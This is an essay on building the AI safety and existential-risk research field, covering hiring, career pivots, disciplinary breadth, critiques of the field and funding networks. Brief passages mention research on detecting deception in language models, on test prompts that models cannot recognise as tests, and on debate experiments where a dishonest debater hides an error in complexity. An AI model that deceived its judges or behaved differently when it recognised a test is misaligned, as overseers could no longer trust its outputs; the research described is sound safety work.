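Outside experience may not help much in field-building. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even a junior field-builder needs a deep understanding of existential risks, a wide network and a good idea of which organisations do what, and all of this changes constantly. The review claims that almost no pools of candidates with such experience exist outside the community.

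When a reader questioned this, the review's author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, since few have "field-building" in their job title. Another reader was not persuaded, noting that the environmental movement has done this sort of work for well over a century. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, is about 130 years old and has around four million members, and religious, labour and health movements also employ people to recruit and organise supporters. Saying that such people are hard to find is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody suitable is available, and if it is true, it is a reason to search harder.

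Grantmaking is another disputed case. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety. If the total were $300 million a year, each would give out an average of $5 million to $10 million. Some started very early in their careers. Julian Hazell, for example, described his post at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, as his first real full-time job in the field after graduate school. Jake Mendel, also of Coefficient Giving, has written that its strategy for technical AI safety is underdeveloped and that even junior grantmakers can help develop it.

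The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommends becoming very good at some area of work before funding it. Critics have complained that grantmakers in AI policy often have little practical experience of advocacy.

One grantmaker, whom the review does not name, defended hiring juniors. In the grantmaker's view, it is usually a better bet to hire someone young and let them learn, because experienced AI safety people would have to give up other valuable work to become grantmakers, experienced outsiders don't always turn out well, and qualities such as initiative and commitment to the mission don't depend on age. The grantmaker also argued that advocacy teaches less than people expect, because its effects are slow and hard to trace, and that experienced advocates often disagree strongly about which of their own actions helped.

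The last argument has some merit. If nobody finds out whether a campaign worked, twenty years of campaigning may mostly make an advocate more confident. But even without knowing a campaign's final effect, advocates learn things that help in judging grant applications, such as how long a bill takes, what a campaign costs, and whether an applicant who claims to know a minister really does. The grantmaker who made the argument had also started young, and might understandably be slow to see what was missing.

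An impressive career does not guarantee good performance either. One organisation told the interviewers that candidates with strong operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled.

### Weeks or years

Several interviewees claimed that a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in weeks to do most non-research jobs, while the judgement and contacts those jobs require take years to build. One organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. That person learned what they needed in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

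A commenter who had run a small regional AI safety group doubted that this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring, which they suspected nobody provides. People in the field have very different ideas about how AI will develop, and the commenter admitted they had once summarized these ideas in a few bullet points and mistaken that for understanding them. The interviewees disagreed about research managers. One thought that even a strong project manager would struggle without some knowledge of the research, while another thought a manager could acquire it in only weeks.

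For some jobs, it matters little exactly how long an experienced professional takes to learn the field. In an invented example, an experienced manager starts at half her eventual effectiveness and improves steadily as she learns. If that takes six weeks, she loses the equivalent of a week and a half of fully effective work. If it takes a year, she loses three months. A recent graduate who already knows the field also starts at half effectiveness, but needs three years to become as good a manager, and loses nine months. Even if the six-week estimate were too low by a factor of eight, the experienced manager would still be the better choice.

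The comparison changes if ignorance of the field leads to expensive mistakes. An office manager who doesn't know why two organisations disagree about interpretability will do little harm, but the head of a funding programme who doesn't know might spend several million dollars on the wrong projects. The commenter also pointed out that a good recruit will expect promotion. An employer who hires someone with little grasp of strategy must either limit her prospects or eventually put her in charge of strategy.

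### What puts off established professionals

In a second round, the same interviewers talked to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and to 7 people who lead organisations or match candidates with jobs. The professionals came from technology, law, government, healthcare and other areas, and averaged 15 years of experience. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had ever made.

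Money is an obvious difficulty for experienced professionals. At least three of them had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and much of the work that leads into the field is unpaid or poorly paid. The MATS stipend works out to roughly $83,000 a year, but it stops after three months unless the fellow wins an extension. Most fellowships also select people for research, and one of the interviewers found only about six programmes for people who want to do anything else.

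Newcomers also lose the standing they had in their old profession. Three organisations admitted that they had difficulty interpreting credentials from elsewhere. A professional with about fifteen years in senior digital product roles found that organisations could not think of any way to use those skills. Several people told a woman with more than twenty years in public health, mostly in government, that former government employees are too rigid for AI work. She replied that public health staff constantly have to make decisions about unfamiliar problems with too little information, as people in AI governance also do.

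Selection can take a long time. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a post managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Several experienced candidates met interviewers who were still learning how to assess their kind of work. Others had to attend tests in person for several days, which is hard for someone with a job, small children or a passport that makes travel difficult. Some government posts require a degree in a particular subject, such as law or public policy.

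Tests of commitment to the field's ideas cause a different problem. Some hiring managers put commitment first, because a recruit can learn the subject later but is unlikely to start caring about it. Others think that anyone who accepts the salary has already shown enough commitment. Both views are reasonable, and nobody has compared how recruits chosen under each one perform. Five people on the hiring side described questions that mostly measured familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes a candidate had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. A well-prepared student might pass such a test without caring much about catastrophe, while a regulator who cares a great deal and has spent 25 years trying to prevent nuclear accidents might fail it.

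Seven of the professionals eventually could no longer justify the effort. Five had begun to build something of their own, such as a consultancy. These interviews probably make the transition look harder than it is, because most participants came forward after reading about how hard it is. The interviewers also did not separate people who had succeeded from people who were still trying.

Organisations clearly have plenty of applicants. One received 670 applications for a single post, and another hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked qualified to go further. Yet posts stay open for months, partly because some employers would rather leave a job vacant than fill it with the wrong person. Whether this caution makes sense depends on how much harm a bad hire does. If the harm equals the loss of a year of the post's work, searching for another six months is worthwhile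 only if it cuts the chance of a bad hire by more than 50 percentage points, which is hardly possible. If the harm equals the loss of three years' work, the search needs to cut that chance by more than about 17 points, which a careful employer might achieve.

### What puts off people at the start

Newcomers straight from university have less to lose than experienced professionals, but they also have less to offer. More people will complete research fellowships in 2026 than the whole field seemed to employ in 2025, and many organisations have nobody free to supervise them. A MATS fellow who gets the longest extension has about fifteen months of income in total, and then needs a job or another grant in a field that depends on donors who can change their minds.

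Some people stay in research by working alone on a grant. This can work badly for beginners, who get time to do research but have nobody to tell them when they have chosen a bad question. Applicants often receive no explanation when they are rejected, so they can't tell whether they lacked a skill, described their skills badly or applied in the wrong month.

Beginners who don't want to do research have even fewer openings. Leaders of student AI safety groups would be natural recruits for field-building, but according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* most of them want to become researchers. Many study computer science, and technical jobs usually pay better. The field may therefore be training its potential organisers for jobs that already have too many applicants.

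Established professionals and beginners compete for some posts, but not all. If a capable head of operations allows an organisation to hire three more researchers, some of those jobs may go to recent fellows. A research manager from another industry who supervises juniors well could have the same effect. Beginners lose out when an organisation spends a fixed budget on one senior researcher instead of two junior ones and the senior researcher doesn't want to supervise anybody.

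### What changing field costs a researcher

Studies of scientists' careers give some idea of what people lose by changing fields. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers have fewer successful publications and fewer citations when they move away from their previous work. This pivot penalty appears across fields, career stages, and levels of productivity, collaboration and funding, and also among researchers who turned to COVID-19. It probably arises partly because researchers' expertise, reputation and contacts remain in the old field.

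The COVID-19 result matters for research on all kinds of disasters, because governments most want scientists to change subject when a catastrophe strikes suddenly. If scientists who switch are at a disadvantage, it makes sense to pay some people to work on threats such as engineered pandemics or crop failure beforehand, even when those threats seem remote.

The penalty seems to begin before a research career starts. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined all 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American public university from 2013 to 2023. It measured the distance between each applicant's previous degree and chosen programme by comparing the language of research abstracts in the two subjects. The subjects differed in 38.5% of applications.

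An average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from 15.0% to about 14.2%, after adjustment for grades, test scores and personal characteristics. This is a relative drop of 5.3%, about the same as for an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower. Students who had changed subject also graduated more slowly. At any given time, those who had not yet finished were 10.7% less likely to graduate than comparable students who had stayed in their subject. By the time half of the students who stayed had graduated, about 46% of those who changed would have.

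Researchers who changed subject published as much as the others and received about as many citations. By the main measure, they were also no more likely to be among the most productive or most cited fifth of their cohort. These results don't fit the view that outsiders do worse research, or the view that they do worse on average but are more often exceptional.

A recommendation from someone in the target field appeared to remove about three quarters of the admission penalty. The result was not statistically significant by the main measure of distance, but it was by two others. If it holds, a professional who wants to enter AI safety might gain more from one project with a respected researcher than from several courses. Applicants who made larger changes of field were somewhat more likely to be women or members of under-represented minorities, so selectors who are wary of people changing fields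 will also slightly reduce the demographic diversity of their intake.

Other studies link changes of direction with success. *Become a better you* (2021) compares the citations of scientists' early and late papers and finds that those whose topics changed most tended to gain the most impact. This may be compatible with the pivot penalty, because a scientist can move far from her original topic over twenty years without ever writing a paper that departs sharply from the previous one. The comparison may also miss scientists who changed direction, failed and left research, because they would have few late papers.

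Timing may matter too. According to *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, physicists who switched topics often early in their careers tended to publish less overall, while those who switched often later tended to publish more. Experience may help people choose better changes, or productive scientists may find it easier to change topics. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

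These results apply best to researchers who enter a mature specialism, such as a chemist who starts to work on interpretability. They apply less well to questions that hardly anyone has studied, where newcomers have few specialists to catch up with. They provide almost no evidence about an operations director who does the same job for a different employer. Citations also partly measure whether a community knows the author, which is a poor guide to whether an outsider's work on food supply after a volcanic winter would be useful to a government.

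### Who arrives when a leader leaves

People who favour newcomers also argue that newcomers ask questions which established researchers have stopped asking. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) offers some indirect support for this. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compares what happened afterwards in the small areas where each had worked with what happened in similar areas whose leading scientist survived.

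After a scientist's death, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the area, relative to the comparison areas, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors had written about 11% of the papers, so in an area with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 to about 9 and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The extra papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. They dealt with the area's main topics but drew on newer ideas, and most did not build on the dead scientist's work.

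Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous expert. However, fewer outsiders entered when the star's surviving collaborators did control grants or journals, or when the researchers in an area were particularly close-knit.

The findings of Azoulay and colleagues are weaker support for young recruits than they may seem. The new arrivals came from other fields, and many may have been experienced scientists, so they were newcomers in the same sense as a nuclear regulator who takes up AI governance. Azoulay and colleagues also mention earlier studies that found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. Distance from a field's leaders may be the useful quality. A recruit of any age can have it, and a student who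 has spent three years in the field's reading groups may have lost it.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences with a different structure, because life scientists mostly work in many small and nearly independent areas. In AI safety, a few organisations employ much of the field, and researchers know one another well. If the pattern held there at all, a leader's departure might make less difference, since the leader's close colleagues would still choose the mentors and grants.

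### How far to move away from a mentor

Most newcomers have to decide how closely to follow the person who trained them. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined about half a million mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It mapped each pair's papers by which ones were cited together, then measured how far the mentee's topics were from the mentor's. Mentees at a moderate distance gathered the most citations over their careers, while those who stayed very close or went very far gathered fewer.

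The most successful mentees often began with a topic that was a sideline for their mentor and later developed their own. In chemistry and neuroscience, mentees who kept writing many papers with their mentor after the first five years had less impact. In physics, mentees had less impact if they wrote too many papers with their mentor during the first five years. Mentees in all three fields did better when they also worked with their mentor's other collaborators.

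For a fellow in AI safety, this suggests taking up a question that her mentor finds interesting but has no time for. If the mentor mainly studies how to detect deception in language models, the fellow might study how to write test instructions that models can't recognise as tests. She would still benefit from the mentor's knowledge without competing directly with the mentor's papers.

The main analysis covers only scientists with careers of at least 30 years, so it leaves out those who tried to become independent early and then had to leave science. It also measures success by citations alone. A MATS fellowship lasts twelve weeks, while a doctorate takes several years, so a fellow who moved away from her mentor's topics in the third week would probably finish nothing. The advice better suits the year after a fellowship, when she chooses her next project.

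### What AI agents do to a beginner's job

AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps such as writing code and running an experiment, can now do some of the work that organisations used to give to beginners. The review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* links recent progress in AI to growing demand for senior staff and predicts that organisations will need fewer and fewer juniors. Employers told John Teichman of MATS roughly the same thing. These are impressions and forecasts, and the review says the field needs more published work on predicting how AI will change hiring needs.

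An AI company's own figures on how much work its agents do would not show whether agents reduce the hiring of beginners. The company has an interest in impressive figures, and they would measure tasks, not jobs. A laboratory whose agents write most of its code could hire fewer beginners, or it could start more projects and hire as many as before. Finding out would require a count of the junior posts that the same organisations advertised and filled each year.

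In an invented example, a senior researcher works 40 hours a week. Each of her projects needs four hours of her own thought and 80 hours of other work, which two juniors do, and she spends two hours a week supervising each junior. AI agents then take over three quarters of the other work, but someone has to check what they produce. The table shows what happens if the senior researcher does the checking herself, which takes two hours per project, or if juniors do it, which takes ten hours per project.

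| Case | Senior hours per project | Projects she can run | Junior posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Agents, and the senior researcher checks their work | 7 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Agents, and juniors check their work | 5.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |

Agents increase the number of projects but reduce the number of junior posts, though almost twice as many posts remain if juniors can do the checking. To keep ten juniors busy, the organisation would need about three and a half senior researchers instead of one if juniors cannot do the checking, and fewer than two if they can. Teichman's interviewees thought that many juniors could not yet do it, since they often accepted badly designed code that senior engineers would have rejected.

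The gain in value is specific to judgement about research. A retired physicist with no background in AI safety might quickly spot that an agent had tested a model on the data it was trained on, while a former hospital manager who is excellent at running an AI safety organisation might be unable to. Agents might also help outsiders who know a subject but can't program. A former nuclear regulator could use one to sort thousands of incident reports from AI companies, and would know better than most programmers which looked wrong.

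The same tools already let applicants produce a polished application in minutes, so employers no longer learn much from the number of applications or the quality of the writing. One recruiter spoke to candidates who could not discuss the experience on their CVs. Unknown candidates of any age can therefore no longer stand out by writing clearly, which was one of the few ways open to them. Many employers now rely on work tests instead, which give a better idea of what people can do but take hours that applicants with jobs and families may not have.

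If organisations stop giving beginners simple experiments, they will have to find another way to teach them judgement. A fellowship could, for instance, give fellows results from AI agents with mistakes deliberately added, and have a mentor go through what each fellow missed. But this would take up mentors' time, which organisations hoped the agents would save.

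## Which disciplines enter and whose methods are used

A discipline can enter a field through its people, its methods or citations of its research. An anthropologist might join an AI safety organisation to train language models and never use anthropological methods there. Her colleagues in computer science might use one of those methods themselves, such as long interviews with factory inspectors. They might also cite a well-known study of how organisations ignore warnings, without changing their own work as a result. Surveys count the people who join, and bibliographies record citations. Changes in method are harder to see, although they probably have the most effect on what a field concludes.

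### What researchers cite

The ten clusters that Jehn and colleagues built from shared references show what researchers in the field read, but give only indirect evidence of how they trained. The climate change cluster, for example, consists mostly of work on the climate by existential risk researchers, with less work on catastrophe by climate scientists. Only two documents in it examine what an existential risk from climate change would be.

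The field began with a narrow set of mostly philosophical discussions and then branched out. The founding texts share more references with papers on AI and climate change than with papers on other subjects. Papers on food security also draw heavily on the founding texts, which directly inspired that line of research. In many other subjects, authors bring up existential risk as a talking point in papers about something else. A bioethicist who cites Bostrom in her introduction, for example, adds to the document count but uses little of the field's work and contributes little to it.

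About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI. Only scattered papers cover nuclear war, although Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the United Nations digital library in which it accounted for 69% of all mentions of existential hazards. Ecosystem collapse is also largely missing. Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers on both subjects had their own communities long before the term "existential risk" was used, and had no reason to adopt it. The same may be true of a University of Helsinki group that studies global food shocks. Its work closely resembles the research on food after a catastrophe but is separate from it.

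In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, the humanities scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods complain of a worse omission, that existential risk scholars almost ignore research on genocide. Their search of JSTOR, a database of mainly humanities and social science publications, returned nearly 44,000 results for "genocide" and little more than 100 for "existential risk". These counts compare a common word with a technical term, so they are better evidence of the size of the neglected literature than of its relevance. But historians of genocide know how governments organise mass killing and why officials go along with it, and anyone who worries about a permanent global dictatorship could use that knowledge.

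About half of the documents in Jehn and colleagues' search shared too few references with the main group to join any cluster. Some only looked isolated because the catalogue had incomplete reference lists. The relevant unclustered documents included many books and several critiques of the field, which suggests that critics and mainstream researchers read different work.

AI safety draws on a narrower mix of subjects. Between 2019 and 2026 the three leading machine learning conferences accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety, according to a language model's classification of every title and abstract. Interpretability made up 28% of them and methods for training models to behave as intended another 20%. Four other technical topics, such as attacks on models and defences against them, bring the total to 89%. Only 26 papers dealt with policy and governance, and three with biological risks. Lawyers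 and political scientists normally publish elsewhere, so these figures don't measure how many of them work on AI safety. The figures do show that safety research at the conferences grew mainly because other machine learning researchers, from many more institutions, joined the field. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a specialised safety organisation or funder, while in 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did.

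### Cremer and Kemp's critique

One of the critiques outside the clusters came from two people who worked at the field's best-known institutes, Carla Zoe Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), they argued that a single outlook dominated the field and that its values and methods were both too weak to rely on. They published a revised version as a book chapter under the same title (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

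Cremer and Kemp call this outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism and total utilitarianism, the two commitments behind Bostrom's idea of humanity's potential, with strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever they expect to be best for the very long run. Its adherents hold that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous numbers of very happy beings, some of them no longer human. They believe that failing to reach this future would be an existential catastrophe, which people have an overwhelming duty to prevent. Cremer and Kemp accept that few authors hold every part of the approach, and treat it as an ideal type, as one might speak of capitalism in general despite the differences between countries.

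The approach has odd consequences. Bostrom's 2013 classification counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without much new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6% favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey with 760 responses from members of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual view can be right, but they object to using one unusual view to define what counts as a threat to everybody.

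The philosopher Toby Ord tried to avoid this problem in *The Precipice*. He defined existential risks as threats to humanity's long-term potential and proposed that people first make the world safe and then work out together what that potential is, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can list the threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it consists of. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but people disagree much more about whether, for example, a permanent return to life without industry would be a catastrophe.

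Existential risk researchers take AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids one at a time and ask whether each could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp think this method favours the most speculative dangers. Scientists have a great deal of climate data, which limits the scenarios anyone can plausibly propose, but they have hardly any data on AI systems that nobody has built, so the worst AI scenarios are difficult to rule out.

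They also object to calculations of expected value, which multiply the value of an outcome by its probability. In an example they take from Bostrom, a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will come to exist gives 10⁵² expected lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by only one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10³² lives, when only about 10¹⁰ people are alive today. Such figures could make almost any sacrifice in the present look worthwhile, even though the probabilities are close to guesses.

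Cremer and Kemp think studying existential risk could itself be dangerous. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers they then kept. Bostrom has discussed a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that officials can stop anyone about to misuse a devastating technology. Cremer and Kemp worry that an aspiring autocrat would find this idea useful. They also complain that the field seldom considers stopping the development of a dangerous technology. They point to the 1976 convention against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research.

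They propose that researchers state their assumptions and study the causes of catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of good societies. They also want the field to adopt methods from climate science and disaster research, recruit people with different beliefs and values, and put its policy recommendations before assemblies of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risks.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. To show that the techno-utopian approach dominates, Cremer and Kemp compare the 1,046 citations that two of Bostrom's papers had received by May 2021 with the 24 for a paper that offered an alternative framework. Bostrom's papers date from 2002 and 2013, and the other from 2018. Per paper per year, the figures are about 39 and 8, roughly a fivefold gap, compared with more than fortyfold in the raw totals. Cremer and Kemp also say that analytic moral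 philosophers dominate the field's highest levels. That may be true of the people who defined its terms and wrote its popular books, but many of its most prolific authors work on food supply.

### How the field received it

Cremer's (2021) forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* reported that the paper she published with Kemp was its 28th version. More than twenty people had reviewed it, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of them as likely sceptics. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. A commenter from Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, replied that anyone who had said this did not speak for the organisation, and the head of another fund offered to pay for more criticism. These replies are reassuring about the funders' intentions, but the reviewers' fear,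 justified or not, might have stopped less determined authors.

Other readers objected to the paper itself. One thought it tackled too much at once and often cited a source for a claim instead of arguing for it. This reader also thought Cremer and Kemp had ignored the case for differential technological development, the policy of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had asked why this should be easier than a ban, but did not give its defenders' answer. The reader also pointed out that future generations can't take part in democratic decisions, so a citizens' assembly represents the living, who may give too little weight to the people longtermists are trying to protect.

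### The statement on pluralism

By 2022 other members of the field were asking similar questions more mildly. In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022) asked how diverse the field was and whether it could have a coherent scientific approach, but did not offer definitive answers. In May 2023 the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held a workshop on the subject. Eighteen participants then signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023), whose principal author was Gideon Futerman of Oxford. They included Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, and Florian Jehn, who later led the literature review.

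The signatories said that they disagreed about methods, evidence and ethics, and that this was useful. They argued that a field should pursue several approaches as a hedge when there is too little evidence to settle on one. They expected disagreement to produce ideas that none of them would have had alone, and a wider membership to help build political coalitions. They said the field often neglects science and technology studies, political science, peace and conflict studies, archaeology, anthropology and sociology. They also wanted more people to decide which approaches receive support.

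The signatories acknowledged that a more varied field would take time and money to build, have more internal conflict and be slower to agree on priorities. But their statement gives no criterion for how much variety is enough. One reader asked them to list which views deserve more attention and which should stay marginal. Another argued that they could not believe all differences are a strength, since they would not welcome more homophobes. Futerman agreed that there had to be limits and said the community would have to negotiate them.

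In the same discussion, Futerman gave an example of what the field had missed. Researchers on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, have long argued about whether to develop the technology at all. He thought that if the field had debated geoengineering and AI side by side, it would have explored much earlier whether to pause or stop developing advanced AI. Nobody can check this claim, though it is specific.

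### The case for specialists and shared assumptions

Defenders of a narrower field can reply that knowledge of a particular hazard matters more than breadth. Most of what we know about food after a nuclear war comes from climate scientists who simulated the smoke and cooling, and from researchers who fed the results into models of crops and trade. They didn't need to agree on a definition of existential risk. The term doesn't appear in Jehn's own paper on growing seaweed after a nuclear war, so his search missed it. If a funder can afford one more researcher on engineered pandemics, a virologist will often be a better choice than a sociologist with a general interest in catastrophe.

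This reply is persuasive about individual hazards, but it leaves open who should study how they combine. A virologist has no special knowledge of what happens when a pandemic interrupts the fertiliser supply. People who answer such questions need to know enough about several subjects to notice when specialists make incompatible assumptions.

Shared assumptions can also help a small group make progress. The best example in Jehn and colleagues' review is research on food security after a catastrophe. Its few main authors have built most of it on two papers from 2015, one of which compared the costs of foods that people could produce without normal sunlight. Later papers examined protein from microbes, food from leaves, nutrition, and the prospects of island nations. The group would probably know much less about these foods if every author had begun by asking whether extinction is bad, or whether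 planners should think about such scenarios at all. But most of these authors are men, and a group that agrees on its starting point may be slow to ask who would control the food.

Commenters on the pluralism statement made a related argument about effective altruism. One thought that most people who try to do good already share a broadly left-wing outlook, and that effective altruists are valuable because they offer something different. If every small community became more like the rest of society, each would become more varied, but the communities would differ less from one another. Whether mixed groups reason better is a separate question.

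### What existential risk scholars took from disaster studies

Researchers who study floods and earthquakes have long known that an event's size is a poor guide to the damage it does. They divide risk into the hazard, the exposure of people and property to it, and their vulnerability, meaning how easily it harms them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the same division, and many researchers now add the response, because what people do about a danger can make it worse.

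An invented example shows how much the extra parts matter. Suppose a volcanic eruption darkens the sky over a region that grows 20% of the world's food and destroys half the harvest there, so the world loses 10% of its food. Researchers have recently proposed the term "global catastrophic food failure" for a shortfall of 5% or more over a period of years, so two such harvests would qualify. Nobody can stop the eruption, but if farmers in the region had seeds that tolerate cold and shade, they might lose only a fifth of the harvest, and the global loss would be 4%. If frightened governments elsewhere then hoarded another 2%, the shortfall would reach 6%, which is above the threshold again even though the eruption was no worse.

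Someone who asks only whether an eruption could kill everyone will concentrate on the largest volcanoes. Considering exposure as well draws attention to moderate volcanoes near important infrastructure, whose eruptions might also be catastrophic. The response matters just as much for solar geoengineering. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet safely for decades, but if a war stopped the spraying, the warming it had masked would quickly return.

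Existential risk scholars had begun to borrow this scheme by 2018, when Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas proposed that the field study vulnerabilities and exposures as well as hazards. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp thought that such proposals had rarely been applied. A 2025 review by Jehn and colleagues listed a series of works that criticised studying one hazard at a time, and described how the field's focus had changed. Kemp co-authored the review, so it is not an independent judgement of how far his side has prevailed.

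Existential risk research seems to have adopted the vocabulary of disaster research more thoroughly than its practices. Disaster researchers hold regular conferences with the people who run emergency services and have close ties with national agencies. Jehn and colleagues recommend that existential risk researchers copy these arrangements, which implies that few have. Dividing a risk into four parts also has limits. When a hazard would reach everyone on Earth, exposure doesn't distinguish one case from another. The division also doesn't supply numbers for any of the parts, so it doesn't make a speculative hazard less speculative.

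### What interpretability researchers rediscovered

A field can also overlook work by its closest neighbours. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were studying the insides of language models before AI safety researchers took up the subject in large numbers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe come from that older community, and their 2024 paper "Mechanistic?" describes how a separate one then grew up in parallel. Researchers in the older community complain that the newcomers rediscover known methods and give them new names.

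In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues adapted causal mediation analysis to find which parts of GPT-2, an early language model, made it expect a nurse to be a woman. Statisticians and social scientists use this method to trace how a cause produces its effect. Vig and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence about a nurse, then replaced one component's value with the value it would have computed if the sentence had been about a man. If the model became more likely to continue with "he", the component carried some of the bias. Interpretability researchers in AI safety later made much the same operation a standard tool, usually called "activation patching".

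Renaming a method does harm mainly when the warnings attached to the old name are lost. By about 2019, researchers in natural language processing had argued at length over whether a model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each word, explain its answers. They had also learned that a simple classifier can often extract information from a model's internal state that the model doesn't use. A newcomer who doesn't know this work may repeat the same mistakes and present the results as new.

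The complaint is only partly fair, because the newcomers also had their own ambitions. They tried to explain whole behaviours component by component and attracted many students to the subject. Some of them cited the earlier work, and many researchers in natural language processing have since adopted the "mechanistic" label for themselves. Nobody has measured how much effort went into rediscovery. Recruiting from more disciplines would not have prevented it, since both groups consist largely of people who train and test neural networks. A mentor who knew the older literature could have prevented it quickly.

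### Attempts to bring other disciplines in

In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, published "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" in the online journal *Distill*. Many plans for aligning AI depend on asking people what they want or which of two answers is better. People have biases, make mistakes and can be misled, so a training method that works in theory might fail with real human judges. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Irving and Askell proposed testing debate with people in every role, because the AI systems of the time could not argue well enough. They thought social scientists should design such experiments, and OpenAI planned to hire some.

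OpenAI ran debates between people, and by 2020 its researchers had found that a dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that the honest one knew it contained an error but could not find it. Language models later became good enough to replace the human debaters. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges answered questions about a text that they could not read in full. They were right 88% of the time after a debate between two models that had read it, compared with 60% without help. Experiments with human judges have thus become an accepted method in AI safety, but computer scientists did much of the later work, and it isn't clear that many social scientists have joined the field.

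The Center for AI Safety invited philosophers more directly, through a 2023 fellowship in San Francisco for about a dozen of them. One was Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who has since defended the broad definition of AI safety with Jacqueline Harding. He also helped edit a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. The special issue was a sensible way to reduce the career penalty for leaving one's discipline, because a philosopher who publishes there gets credit from other philosophers.

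PIBBSS, a programme that began in 2022, pairs researchers from subjects such as biology, neuroscience and physics with mentors in AI safety. One project it supported shows how a newcomer can bring a method into the field. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and his colleagues used computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what an ideal observer must keep track of to predict a process. For a simple random process, they calculated that an ideal predictor's uncertainty would form a particular fractal pattern. They then trained a small network, similar to a language model, on data from that process and found the same pattern in its internal activations. A group trained only in machine learning would probably not have looked for it. The process was far simpler than human language, so the theory may explain much less about commercial models.

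### AI ethics and AI safety

Many social scientists, lawyers and philosophers already work on AI ethics, which includes bias, privacy and accountability. They could be a large source of recruits and methods for AI safety, but the two communities seldom work together. *Mind the Gap!*, the keyword study of conference papers on the two subjects, also found that more than 80% of co-authorships stayed within one community. About 5% of the papers supplied over 85% of the links between the two.

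The two groups are nearly the same size, so if authors had chosen partners without regard to subject, about half of the collaborations would have been between the groups. The actual separation is therefore strong, but some of it is unavoidable because people write papers with others who work on the same problem. A similar pattern would appear between organic and inorganic chemists. The researchers also drew their papers from machine learning and language conferences, so they missed the lawyers and sociologists of AI who publish in their own journals.

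The lack of contact causes practical problems. Someone who has spent ten years testing hiring software for bias knows how companies limit what outside testers can see, and those who test models for dangerous abilities face the same difficulty. Such knowledge passes between the communities through a few people. When the researchers removed a small number of these people from their map, the communities became much more separate.

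## Networks, referrals and concentrated funding

Knowledge passes between AI ethics and AI safety through a small number of well-connected people. Jobs and money within AI safety are distributed in much the same way. Perhaps 9,000 people have helped write an AI safety paper, but a far smaller group decides who gets hired, which organisations can afford to hire, and who trains the next cohort. Employers tend to choose people their colleagues know, and most employers outside the AI companies depend on a few donors. Employers' staff later mentor newcomers and advise donors, and many of the people involved live around San Francisco or in London.

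### Hiring people whom somebody knows

The two career changers who interviewed hiring staff about operations and management jobs also asked where recruits came from. Four interviewees named a personal connection as the most common route, and all but one of the others implied the same. For example, someone approached an acquaintance, a departing employee recommended a successor, or two people had met at a conference. Some organisations took research managers from past fellowship cohorts. Open advertising often brought in few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field.

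Fewer than ten people gave these answers, but would-be researchers who applied to MATS also did better if they had a referee at an AI safety organisation.

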